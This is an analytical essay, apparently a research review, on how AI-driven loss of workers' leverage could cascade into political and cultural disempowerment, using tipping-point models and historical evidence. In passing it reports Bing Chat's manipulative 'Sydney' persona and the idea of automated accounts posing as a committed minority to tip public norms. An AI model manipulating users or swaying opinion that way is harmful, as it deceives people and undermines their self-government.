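Historians and political scientists disagree about how often workers forced anyone to concede the vote. Collier and Mahoney (1995), in *Labor and Democratization*, compared 11 countries that became democracies between 1848 and 1931 with seven transitions between 1976 and 1989, all in Europe and Latin America. They traced each case through its history, so their evidence consists of patterns and has no effect sizes. For the earlier group they found four patterns:

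| How democracy came | Labour's part | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large working class existed | None | Switzerland 1848, Denmark 1848, Chile 1874 |
| Pressure from the middle classes | None; mostly hostile or indifferent | France 1848 and 1875, Argentina 1912, Spain 1931 |
| Politicians seeking new voters | None, or divided over how to respond | England 1867 and 1884, Italy 1912, Uruguay 1919 |
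| A joint project | Labour parties and unions demanded it | Norway 1898, Denmark 1915, Sweden 1918 |

Labour was a leading force in only three of the 11 countries. England's 1867 Reform Act gave the vote to roughly two-thirds of working-class men, and Collier and Mahoney argue that protest did little to bring it about. The Conservative leader Disraeli wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals and believed that many workers would vote for his party. Seven years later the Conservatives clearly won an election for the first time in 33 years. Collier and Mahoney acknowledge that some scholars see the reforms partly as a response to earlier working-class movements, a view closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's.

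If Disraeli's calculation explains the reform, rights can come from competition among elites. Automation wouldn't remove that competition, since a politician can still want the votes of people who don't work. It would therefore help protect political rights even if workers lost their economic leverage.

Labour may have mattered more for keeping democracy than for winning it. Of the eight countries where labour had no leading part, four (Chile, Argentina, Uruguay and Spain) lost their democracies and appear again among the later transitions. None of the three Scandinavian countries (Norway, Sweden and Denmark) appears again. Collier and Mahoney allow that a weaker working class may help explain why some democracies were less stable. But with so few cases, a split this favourable to the Scandinavian countries would occur by chance about one time in five. Those countries also share much besides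 their labour movements, so a common driver could explain the difference.

Collier and Mahoney found that in all seven later transitions, workers were important members of the opposition and explicitly demanded democracy. In some, their protests helped make the country ungovernable and destabilised the regime. Together with Dahlum and colleagues' results, this makes it hard to claim that labour mattered only in the early industrial era. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, likewise ask for more attention to citizens' capacity for collective action, but also to the strength of a new democracy's institutions. Strong institutions may explain a wide margin even where labour is weak.

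### States that live on oil

Kulveit compares a future state run on AI to oil-rich states, which allow a rough test of the protective version of the tipping equation. If that version is correct, political rights should be harder to sustain in those states.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found this pattern in data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of non-mineral commodities did not. He tested three explanations: governments with oil money keep taxes low and hand out favours, they build stronger security forces, and their economies grow without the social changes that usually support democracy. The first two closely resemble the tax and repression channels.

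Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons mix the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. A country with a weak state and little industry may come to rely on oil and also be authoritarian for reasons that predate the oil. They assembled longer historical series and followed each country over time. Increases in a country's reliance on resources weren't associated with authoritarianism, and in many of their analyses resources were associated with more democracy.

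The two results are easier to reconcile if oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and argued that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. Averaging over a century or more would hide this change. If they are right, owning the source of income frees a state from depending on its citizens, and merely having it within its borders does not. The corresponding question for AI is whether governments or private companies would collect the profits.

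None of these studies shows a fold. Ross's study compares levels, and a smooth effect or a common driver could produce the differences it found. Haber and Menaldo's result suggests that a common driver explains at least part of them. Andersen and Ross's conclusion is about dictatorships that fail to become democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one, so it is a better guide than Saudi Arabia to what established institutions can withstand. But Norway's other industries, hospitals and schools still needed its people. AI could remove that need across the whole economy, so the Norwegian case may understate the risk of crossing the threshold.

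### Robots and votes

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied automation in countries that were already democracies, using data on voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how automation has affected them, since someone displaced by a robot may now work in a shop. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before the robots came. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do each occupation's work and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

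People who were more vulnerable on this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for nativism, cultural traditionalism and other known influences. *Political consequences of technological change that benefits low-skilled workers* cites a 2018 study by Frey and colleagues, which found that US regions with more exposure to industrial robots were more likely to vote for Trump.

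This is better evidence that the economy affects politics than the history of the franchise, because it connects a particular technology to particular voters. It shows votes for some parties rising with exposure, but no sign of an abrupt change or a second stable state. Voting for a radical party is also a use of political rights, so it would count as movement towards the political threshold only if it led to something further, such as a government that weakens courts or elections. Discontented voters could equally demand policies that protect their jobs.

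### How much leverage workers have in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement of workers by AI, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. New workers are usually the easiest to replace, so this group had little structural power to lose. The gap may do more to weaken unions, because people who never enter an occupation don't join its union. It could even strengthen experienced workers for a while if firms that stopped training juniors later find seniors scarce.

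Employment is an imperfect proxy for leverage, which depends on what happens when people stop working. Workers can lose leverage before they lose their jobs. If an AI system could take over the work of an office's 100 clerks within a day, a strike would achieve nothing, even though all 100 still have jobs. Leverage can also survive in a few jobs after most have gone. If the office instead keeps only ten people, whom it can't replace, employment has fallen by 90%, but those ten can bargain hard.

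Labour's share of income has a different weakness, which is that it can hold steady while most workers become replaceable. Kulveit and colleagues put the share at about 60% for the United States, but that figure includes the pay of executives and a few very highly paid specialists. The measure is most useful for the tax channel, where how much people earn matters more than how easily employers could replace them.

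Strikes measure disruption more directly, but a year with few strikes may mean that labour is either weak or strong, because workers who can get what they want through government have less need to strike. In *The Power Resource Theory Revisited*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2019) analysed more than 2,000 strikes in 103 Swedish towns between the wars and found that Social Democratic power reduced strikes in some of them. A better measure would record how much output falls, and for how long, when a given group of workers strikes.

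Even an accurate measure might give little warning, because in the tipping equation about four-fifths of the fall in the political threshold happens only when labour leverage tips. Small changes in 2026 are therefore equally consistent with a sharp loss later and with a smooth adjustment in which most people keep work that others need.

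## Cultural change, backlash and the order of events

Whether people defend their political rights depends partly on what they expect others to do. Someone who would march with a thousand people may stay at home if they expect only ten. Norms, the unwritten rules that people follow partly because others do, also depend on expectations, so they can change abruptly.

### Why norms can tip

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must join an action before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to apply to strikes, voting and the adoption of new technology too.

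In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, although the two are almost identical.

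For any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r has joined at one moment, the share at the next is F(r), so the crowd settles where

F(r) = r

There may be several such points. Suppose 10% of people adopt a new habit whatever others do, 60% follow it whenever at least 40% of people do, and 30% never will. If nobody has the habit at first, adoption stops at 10%. If a campaign briefly raises adoption to 40%, it climbs to 70% and stays there after the campaign ends. The habit therefore has two stable states under the same conditions, as a tipping model requires. To undo the change, adoption would have to be pushed back below 40%.

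A norm can also tip when opinion becomes more divided, even if the average opinion hasn't moved. Granovetter applied his equation to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. According to the equation, about 4% of the crowd riots if the curve's standard deviation is 12 points, and everyone riots if it is 13. The wider curve contains slightly more people with very low thresholds, and at a standard deviation of about 12.2 the low resting point disappears in a fold.

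Granovetter didn't test the model on real crowds, and its sensitivity to a single person comes partly from an unrealistic assumption. As Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out, his people are perfectly consistent, so someone with a threshold of 2 never joins a lone rioter. They made behaviour slightly random by giving each person a probability of joining of

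p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage who have already joined. With one person rioting, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so the missing person matters much less. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness largely removed the unpredictability. It also sometimes started movements that had too few instigators, especially in large groups. On this evidence, one stubborn person is unlikely to hold a society's norms in place, but a movement that looks dead may start by itself.

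Outsiders often can't see people's thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that revolutions are sudden because people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Kuran later used the same idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 in Granovetter's second crowd comes to need only one companion, the next broken window starts a riot of 100, even though nobody has said anything new in public.

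This theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because it implies that the decisive evidence was hidden until then. The same process can also undo norms that most people would want to keep. If many citizens support free elections mainly because they think everyone else does, that support could vanish just as quickly.

### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) report experimental evidence that a minority can tip a norm. They paid 10 groups of 20 participants to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers' confederates began pushing for another. Participants joined groups at random and could interact with everyone in their group, according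 to the paper's supplementary materials.

Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* reports that minorities of 17%, 19% and up to 21% had no substantial effect, while minorities of 25% or more changed the norm. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola says that a minority of 24% has very little effect. But the largest minority known to have failed was 21%, so these results place the threshold between 21% and 25%.

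Because the researchers controlled the size of the minority, this is better evidence of causation than a historical comparison. But the norm was very simple. The participants' main reason to prefer one word to another was to match their partners, and no government or employer defended the old one. The confederates also never gave up, whereas Centola notes that real movements tend to give up when progress stalls, even if they are just short of the threshold. And a game that pays people to agree has more than one stable outcome by design. The experiment shows that a minority can move a group from one such outcome to another, but not that political norms have two stable states.

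If the result carried over to public debate, automated accounts could cheaply serve as the committed minority. In an online discussion among 75 people, adding 25 automated accounts that never change their position would make them a quarter of the participants. It is unclear whether people would respond to these accounts as they did to the confederates, and this might depend on whether they recognised the accounts as automated. People defending an old norm could use the same tactic.

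### What work, governments and AI do to culture

Loss of labour leverage could affect culture by changing who is willing to act and who is connected to whom. Granovetter notes that being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for someone in an insecure job, and he expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. AI that makes workers easier to replace could therefore discourage strikes before anyone loses a job. Macy and Evtushenko cite his point that a movement can stall if the next person who would join isn't connected to those who already have. Workplaces provide many of these connections. These predictions come from a model, and neither paper tests them on workers.

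Work is also a source of status. In a society where few people work, those without jobs might come to seem less entitled to a say in politics, which would be a destabilising link. People might equally stop judging one another by their jobs and value citizenship more. Anelli and colleagues' study of robots and voting doesn't show which is more likely, but its result held after they accounted for cultural attitudes, which suggests that the economy can affect politics without first changing culture.

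Governments influence culture through the media, and they can also do so through AI. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests, which is consistent with China's binding content rules for generative AI. The tests show that political rules can shape what a model writes, but they don't measure whether its readers change their minds. Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk and his company xAI, for example, have described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Jedlička expects early choices of this kind to leave traces in later models.

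AI can also affect culture directly. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI could displace people: by producing stories, images and analysis, by selecting what reaches an audience, and by replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out their values. The paper's evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

For production, he cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. This shows that AI can compete for readers, but it doesn't measure how much of what they read is written by AI. For selection, he says that social media algorithms radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade of deployment. The works he cites for this claim are from 2014, too early to document most of that decade.

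On the third mechanism, Sahoo cites research by Hohenstein and colleagues showing that AI in conversations affects people's language and relationships. Jedlička reports an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Both findings make it plausible that people will treat machines as companions, but the studies were too short to show a lasting change in a society's norms.

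Sahoo also describes a small case of AI influencing AI. In February 2023, users drew a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney out of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Later models may have been trained on news articles and posts about it, and people could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo interprets this as AI spreading a cultural strain through its own training. But journalists and users did much of the spreading, and models trained on similar text might behave alike even if none had learned from Sydney, in which case the shared text would be a common driver.

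In the worked examples, culture takes about a decade to react, but there is some evidence that parts of it have sped up. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (Schneider and Gros, 2019) found that the average album spent about 13 weeks of a year in the American and German charts in 1990 and about five by 2014/15. The British and Dutch charts showed no such pronounced trend over their whole histories. If norms had sped up by the same factor of 2.6, the step from the economy to culture that took about two centuries would still take nearly 80 years. Albums are also a poor guide to norms, since changing what one listens to takes almost no effort and requires nobody else's agreement.

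The 2023 strike by screenwriters in the United States, whose union demanded limits on the use of AI, is an example of culture influencing other systems. The writers' bargaining power came from their jobs, but their demand also drew on a norm that people should write the stories other people watch. A strong norm like this is a stabilising link from culture to the economy, because it keeps people employed in some work that machines could do more cheaply.

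### When a backlash protects rights

English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Jedlička uses both cases to argue that people rarely accept disruptive technology passively, but concedes that the direct impact of such protests was often short-lived. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death, so their protest initially gave the state more power against them.

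The Swing Riots, a protest against machines that destroyed jobs, helped to extend political rights but did little for the protesters themselves. In their study of the Great Reform Act, Aidt and Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Parliament widened the franchise the following year, though most farm labourers got the vote only in 1884. Other pressures for reform were already strong, so the riots were at most one cause among several.

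By August 2026, when Jedlička published his paper, the reaction to AI included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by feeding them bad data, and union bargaining. He calls this a rehearsal of Luddism and says the protests aren't large enough to halt the spread of AI. He thinks they could grow, partly because many affected workers are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He cites surveys in which the public was divided over AI's effects on jobs and over whether to trust it.

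Jedlička finds legislators divided too. The European Union and China have binding rules on AI, whereas the United States has relied largely on voluntary risk management. He expects Europe's social protections to soften the effects of job losses, and China's Communist Party to manage them through its control over the economy and public debate. Both approaches could keep a country calm, but China's would do so by strengthening its rulers. Jedlička presents the AI rules as products of different institutions and doesn't show that job losses prompted any of them.

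In the tipping model, a backlash helps political rights if it reduces the pressure on institutions, and the reduction needed depends heavily on timing. In the example where political pressure is 0.25, the economy's tipping lowers the political threshold to 0.169.

| When the backlash takes effect | Reduction in political pressure needed |
|---|---|
| Before or as the economy tips | 0.08 |
| Up to nearly five years later, while institutions are still tipping | At most 0.22 |
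| After institutions have tipped, with labour leverage still lost | 0.85 |

The same movement might therefore need to be about ten times as strong if it formed too late. These numbers depend on the same assumed values as before, but the order of the three rows follows from hysteresis, so it should hold for any institutions that behave like the model.

A backlash can also fail even if it comes early. Suppose it takes 0.10 off the pressure on institutions but turns violent, and the government uses the disorder as a reason to suspend some rights, which adds 0.05. The net reduction of 0.05 is less than the 0.08 needed, so the institutions tip. Kiflemariam and Knutsen found that violent movements more often preceded undemocratic changes of regime, so the risk is not only theoretical. Jedlička warns that an uprising that rulers suppress may strengthen the existing order for decades.

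He also expects a countermovement. People whose income depends on AI companies could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, as he calls it, with the companies' owners and oppose those who have lost their jobs or autonomy. If AI first enriches a large group of employees and investors, this bloc could be powerful before the opposition organises. Redistribution could shrink the opposition by meeting its main demand. Redistribution would help political rights most if people kept some control over the payments, given Kulveit and colleagues' warning about incomes paid by the state.

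Records of past unrest don't show how often protesters prevail. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents on a grid. An agent adopts a neighbour's opinion with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the population, but never returns to an opinion it has held before. One new opinion appears in each round. In the simulation, long quiet periods alternate with short ones in which another opinion takes over.

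Jochim and Bornholdt compared the takeovers in their model with counts of political violence. In the Chinese and American records, violent five-year periods tended to follow one another, with a correlation of about 0.65 between neighbouring periods. In 11 European series this clustering was weak or absent. Violence in China and the United States also rose faster and faster towards its peaks, as in the model. Unrest that lasts for decades could give slow institutions time to respond. But nobody in the model can return to the old opinion, so a takeover always replaces it. Jochim and Bornholdt acknowledge that real contests may end in favour of the existing order. They counted violent events and had no data on who won.

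### Which domain goes first

In most of the worked examples, the economy tipped first. Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture* that a cascade is more likely to start in culture. People notice when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop mattering, he says, but culture shapes what they want, so they may not experience a change in it as a loss. In his account, a culture that no longer serves people then produces politics that doesn't serve them either. Bad politics produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and changes culture further.

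This describes a ring. In the three-domain calculation, a ring of equally strong links gave the same odds whichever domain tipped first. Culture would be most likely to tip first if it had the narrowest margin before tipping or came under pressure earliest, but Sahoo measures neither.

His point about concealment is more relevant to resistance than to the order of events. A change that nobody notices needn't happen early, but it is unlikely to provoke a backlash, so it would remove the stabilising links described above. Even then, the public may be quiet because AI has changed what people want, leaving little hidden opposition, or because people are hiding what they want, as in Kuran's account, in which case a sudden revolt could follow. Sahoo's paper contains a definition, a narrative and a detailed plan for regulation. It includes a formula for an index of human influence over culture,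 but no data to calculate it. Its formal propositions are about the proposed regulations, and it has no model of how a change in culture would spread.

Sahoo also wrote *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, so the two papers are not independent accounts. In *Policy myopia*, all three domains decline at the same time. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Institutions move staff and money from prevention to emergencies, lose the expertise to question AI recommendations, and delegate more decisions to AI. The values built into the AI systems then become hard to change.

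The paper does contain a model. With its main parameter values, an institution's capacity to challenge AI changes each year according to

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

where C is the capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and u is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Delegation rises as capacity falls. With complete delegation and no use, an institution loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% of the original left after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these values, at 8 to 12 with faster losses and at 40 to 50 with slower ones.

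He treats the existence of a point of no return in all three cases as a robust result. But the equation assumes irreversibility, because it has no term that raises capacity and so capacity could not recover under any values. If training restored 5% of the original capacity each year, the institution would keep about 29% of it indefinitely, even with complete delegation. The equation also describes a single institution and has no terms for the economy or culture, so the model doesn't test the narrative's claim that three domains decline simultaneously.

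Using United States federal budget data, Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right as stated, because they imply total federal spending of around $175 billion, and the actual total is several trillion. They may be shares of some smaller category. Even if the fall is real, it reflects one government's priorities, mostly from before that government could delegate decisions to AI, and Sahoo says the pattern needs testing in other countries.

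Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both also neglect differences between countries and early decisions that become hard to reverse. He also describes reactance, a psychological mechanism in which people who feel they are losing a freedom try to restore it. On this account, some users could turn against a chatbot that guides them too firmly, while others grow attached to it.

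Jedlička's main proposal reverses the usual order. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could transform politics before the technology exists, much as depositors' fears can cause a bank run. In the tipping model, this "social singularity" would be a cultural change that affects politics before the economy has tipped. If it produced a movement for political rights, the movement would come when the smallest reduction in pressure is enough. It could also produce a rush to build AI, since people who think something is inevitable may prefer to profit from it.

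Jedlička offers no model or new data, and he describes his historical cases as aids to thinking. The cases make it hard to assume that society would stay passive, but they can't show that resistance would be strong enough. His mechanisms can also push in either direction, so almost any outcome would fit them. He concedes that later work needs to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. He expects countries to differ, so comparing those where automation has gone equally far but the public has reacted differently could help.

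## Detecting and interrupting a cascade

A much weaker backlash can interrupt a cascade if it comes before institutions tip, so an early warning would be valuable. Ecologists and climate scientists look for one by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

### Critical slowing down

As a valley grows shallower, a ball that someone nudges up its side takes longer to roll back. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + c, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate

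r = 3x*² − 1

where x* is the resting point. At the fold x* is −0.577, so r is zero and the system no longer recovers. The approach to this point is called critical slowing down.

Researchers can't deliberately disturb a parliament and time its recovery, but small random shocks disturb every real system. When recovery is slow, the effects of old shocks persist and new ones add to them. Successive measurements then become more alike (higher autocorrelation), and the state moves further from its resting point (higher variance). Fang and colleagues derive both signals from this equation. For measurements one time unit apart, the autocorrelation is e^(−r), and the variance is proportional to 1/r.

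| Pressure c | Recovery rate r | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Near a fold, r² falls in a straight line if the pressure rises steadily, so a forecaster can estimate the threshold by extending the line to zero. A line through the values of r² at pressures of 0.20 and 0.30 reaches zero at 0.373, close to the true threshold of 0.385.

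Fang and colleagues describe a study that found rising autocorrelation and variance in North Atlantic temperature and salinity records from 1900 to 2020, which suggests that the overturning circulation has become less stable. But Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded in 2024 that historical data are too uncertain to predict when such systems will tip.

The method works only if the pressure rises slowly and the random shocks are small. A coup or a crash can push a system past a tipping point without any slowing beforehand. Slowing can also precede a change that isn't a tipping point, as Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013. Even real slowing may be of no practical use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) concludes for the collapse of honey bee colonies. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) describes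 a similar problem for epidemics.

Political data are extensive but sparse in time. The dataset behind the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Suppose a researcher compares two periods of 30 yearly scores from one country, and political pressure was 0.20 in the earlier period and 0.30 in the later one. The autocorrelation rises by about 0.16, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.24. Pressure could therefore rise from half of its critical level to more than three-quarters without a detectable change in autocorrelation.

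### Why the second domino gives so little warning

Klose and colleagues found that in a domino cascade, autocorrelation and variance rose in the first system before it tipped but stayed constant in the second. The first system's jump lowers the second system's threshold below its current state, so the second system tips without first drifting towards the threshold.

In the one-way example with a coupling strength of 0.2, institutions that will survive the economy's jump look much like those that won't. Just before the economy tips, institutions under a pressure of 0.16, which survive, recover at a rate of 1.31, while those under a pressure of 0.18, which don't, recover at a rate of 1.23. To distinguish these two rates with ordinary statistical confidence, an observer would have to watch each system for about 3,000 time units, or 3,000 years if the time unit for politics is a year, however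 often they took measurements.

A two-phase cascade gives more warning because the second system settles for a while after the first has tipped. At 0.16, the institutions' recovery rate drops from 1.31 to 0.27, so their variance rises almost fivefold. Klose and colleagues also found a step like this, but they found no step height above which the second system always tips. At 0.10, the variance doubles even though the institutions are in little danger unless something else adds to the pressure. Klose and colleagues recommend combining the statistics with models of how the specific systems work.

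Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested whether extending the trend in r² could predict tipping within a fixed period. They measured how well the forecast separated 100 simulated runs that tipped in that period from 100 that did not. For a single system under steadily rising pressure, the forecast worked well shortly before tipping, but its skill fell quickly at longer horizons. It was less reliable when the pressure rose towards the threshold and then fell. The system did slow down in those runs, but the forecast depended on the trend continuing.

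They then simulated a slow upstream system acting on a downstream system 20 times as fast. The forecast kept some skill when the link lasted and the downstream system tipped after the upstream one. When the link acted only while the upstream system was changing, as with meltwater from a collapsing ice sheet, the downstream system started and finished tipping during the upstream transition. The forecast was then no better than a random guess, because a trend from before the upstream system tips contains no information about a push that hasn't begun. Any useful warning has to come during the upstream transition, when little time remains.

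A slow shift in norms that tips the law partway through would be a social example. The simulations don't cover an economy that reacts faster than politics, or systems that influence each other. If the economy is fast and institutions are slower, the most useful warning sign may be the tipping of the economy itself, because at the speeds assumed earlier, the institutions wouldn't pass the point of no return until nearly five years later.

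That is a reason to monitor labour leverage more closely than political fluctuations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money AI spends without supervision. Such measures could show human influence declining, but they can't show where the threshold is. Nor can anyone infer much about politics from an economic warning sign without knowing how strongly the two are linked.

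### Asking experts about one domain given another

The method Kriegler and colleagues used for the climate would be easy to apply to social systems. Experts would estimate the chance that political rights fail within, say, 20 years, then estimate it again assuming labour leverage had already collapsed. They would need to understand both domains and share a definition of failure precise enough that they all judge the same event.

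A common driver can make unconnected domains appear linked. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out powerful or weak. If it is powerful, the economy tips with a probability of 0.8 and politics with a probability of 0.4, independently. If it is weak, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Overall, politics tips with a probability of 0.25. But news that the economy has tipped makes powerful AI more likely, so a careful expert would raise that estimate to 0.34. The two estimates give a probability ratio of 1.36, even though tipping in the economy has no effect on politics.

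Asking separately about each level of AI progress would remove the error, because the ratio is 1 in both cases. The economics working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* already uses this design. It collected forecasts for the American economy, including some that assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), included 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes a forecasting tournament with similar questions, including one about what would happen to jobs without further AI progress.

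These projects cover the link from AI to the economy. The same panels could estimate how likely political rights are to fail under rapid progress, with and without a collapse in labour leverage. The difference between the two probabilities would be an estimate of the economy's effect on politics, though only an opinion about an event nobody has seen.

### Comparing the timing of past events

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by using historical records from many countries. They need the dates of political changes, economic measurements from before each change, and enough cases to account for other differences between countries.

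In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 23 periods between 1995 and 2020 in which elected leaders weakened democracy, in 22 countries. They found that unequal countries were more likely to be in such a period. The estimated probability in any given year was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for South Africa. The periods lasted nine years on average, so these percentages are not the chance that erosion begins in a given year. The association appeared in more than 100 versions of the analysis, but it concerns inequality, which can rise while workers remain hard to replace.

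After allowing for inequality and national income, Rau and Stokes also found that the odds of erosion rose by about 20% a year. They interpret this as evidence of contagion between leaders who learn from one another. A common driver, such as new media technology that reached many countries at the same time, would produce the same trend.

Earlier waves of political change give reason to take that alternative seriously. In *Diffusion or Confusion?*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016) argue that clustered economic and international shocks bring down dictatorships, and that influence from other countries matters mainly for what happens next. According to the Hertie School's *Does democracy diffuse?*, their data cover 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) similarly concludes that abrupt shifts of power among leading states helped produce the twentieth century's waves of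 democracy, fascism and communism.

Comparing regions of one country controls for some of the shocks they share. Schechtl (2025) found that democracy scores fell in American states as their wealth inequality rose. His method controls for permanent differences between states and for anything that affects every state equally in a given year, but not for a driver that hits some states harder. If automation both enriched owners and closed union halls in the industrial Midwest, the result would overstate the effect of wealth inequality. Causation could also run the other way, with legislatures affecting wealth inequality.

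### Shocks that hit one domain

The strongest evidence would come from an event that changed only workers' bargaining power. American right-to-work laws come fairly close. They stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees, which weakens unions without automating any jobs.

Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson's *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018) estimated the political effects of right-to-work laws between 1980 and 2016. It compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where local conditions are similar but only one state has the law. Turnout was two percentage points lower in right-to-work counties after the law passed, and fewer working-class candidates served in legislatures. The Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5%, according to The Nation's *How the Right’s War on Unions Is Killing the Democratic Party*.

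A legislature that passes a law to weaken unions may also pass stricter voting rules. Party control would then be a common cause of both, and comparing counties across the state border wouldn't remove its effect. However, Feigenbaum and colleagues found that unions gave less money to Democrats and that fewer potential Democratic voters were contacted, which supports a real link through unions. Marxist Sociology's *“Right-to-Work” Laws Really Work…Just Not the Way You Think They Do* objects that such comparisons miss wider effects, including on what new workers think is possible. Those effects could cross state borders, which would make the measured difference too small.

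Even a clean experiment would not give the coupling strength directly. In the tipping equation, a small change in labour leverage shifts politics by

shift in politics = (d/2) × shift in leverage / r

Suppose a law moves leverage by 0.1 and politics by 0.009. If political institutions are sturdy and recover at a rate of 1.10, the strength of their link to leverage, d, is about 0.20. If they are fragile and recover at 0.27, d is about 0.05. A strong link to sturdy institutions and a weak link to fragile ones could therefore produce the same result, and political data are too sparse to provide the recovery rate needed to tell them apart.

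### Wider margins or weaker links

Without good estimates, policymakers can still compare interventions under assumed values. In the three-domain chain, if the economy has tipped and each link has a strength of 0.3, the probability that all three domains tip is 0.09.

| Intervention | Politics tips | All three tip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Halve the link from the economy to politics | 0.15 | 0.045 |
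| Halve the link from politics to culture | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Add 0.1 to both margins | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.2 to the margin of politics only | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Cut the link from politics to culture | 0.30 | 0 |

Halving either link is equally effective against a full cascade, but only halving the earlier link protects politics. Adding all the extra margin to politics works better than splitting it. The table can't show which intervention is most cost-effective, because nobody knows how much it would cost to raise the political margin by 0.1.

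Cutting the last link is less effective when a common driver is present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI brings down both politics and culture directly, whatever the links. The chance that all three domains tip is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.09, or 0.181. Cutting the link between politics and culture lowers this to 0.10, which removes less than half of the risk, whereas it would remove all of it without the common driver.

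A milder driver might reduce both margins by 0.2 without making either domain certain to tip. The chance that both domains tip is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and cutting the link reduces it to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The cut prevents more cascades than it did without the driver, but the remaining risk is still higher than the original 0.09. Cutting the link and restoring the lost margins would bring the risk to zero.

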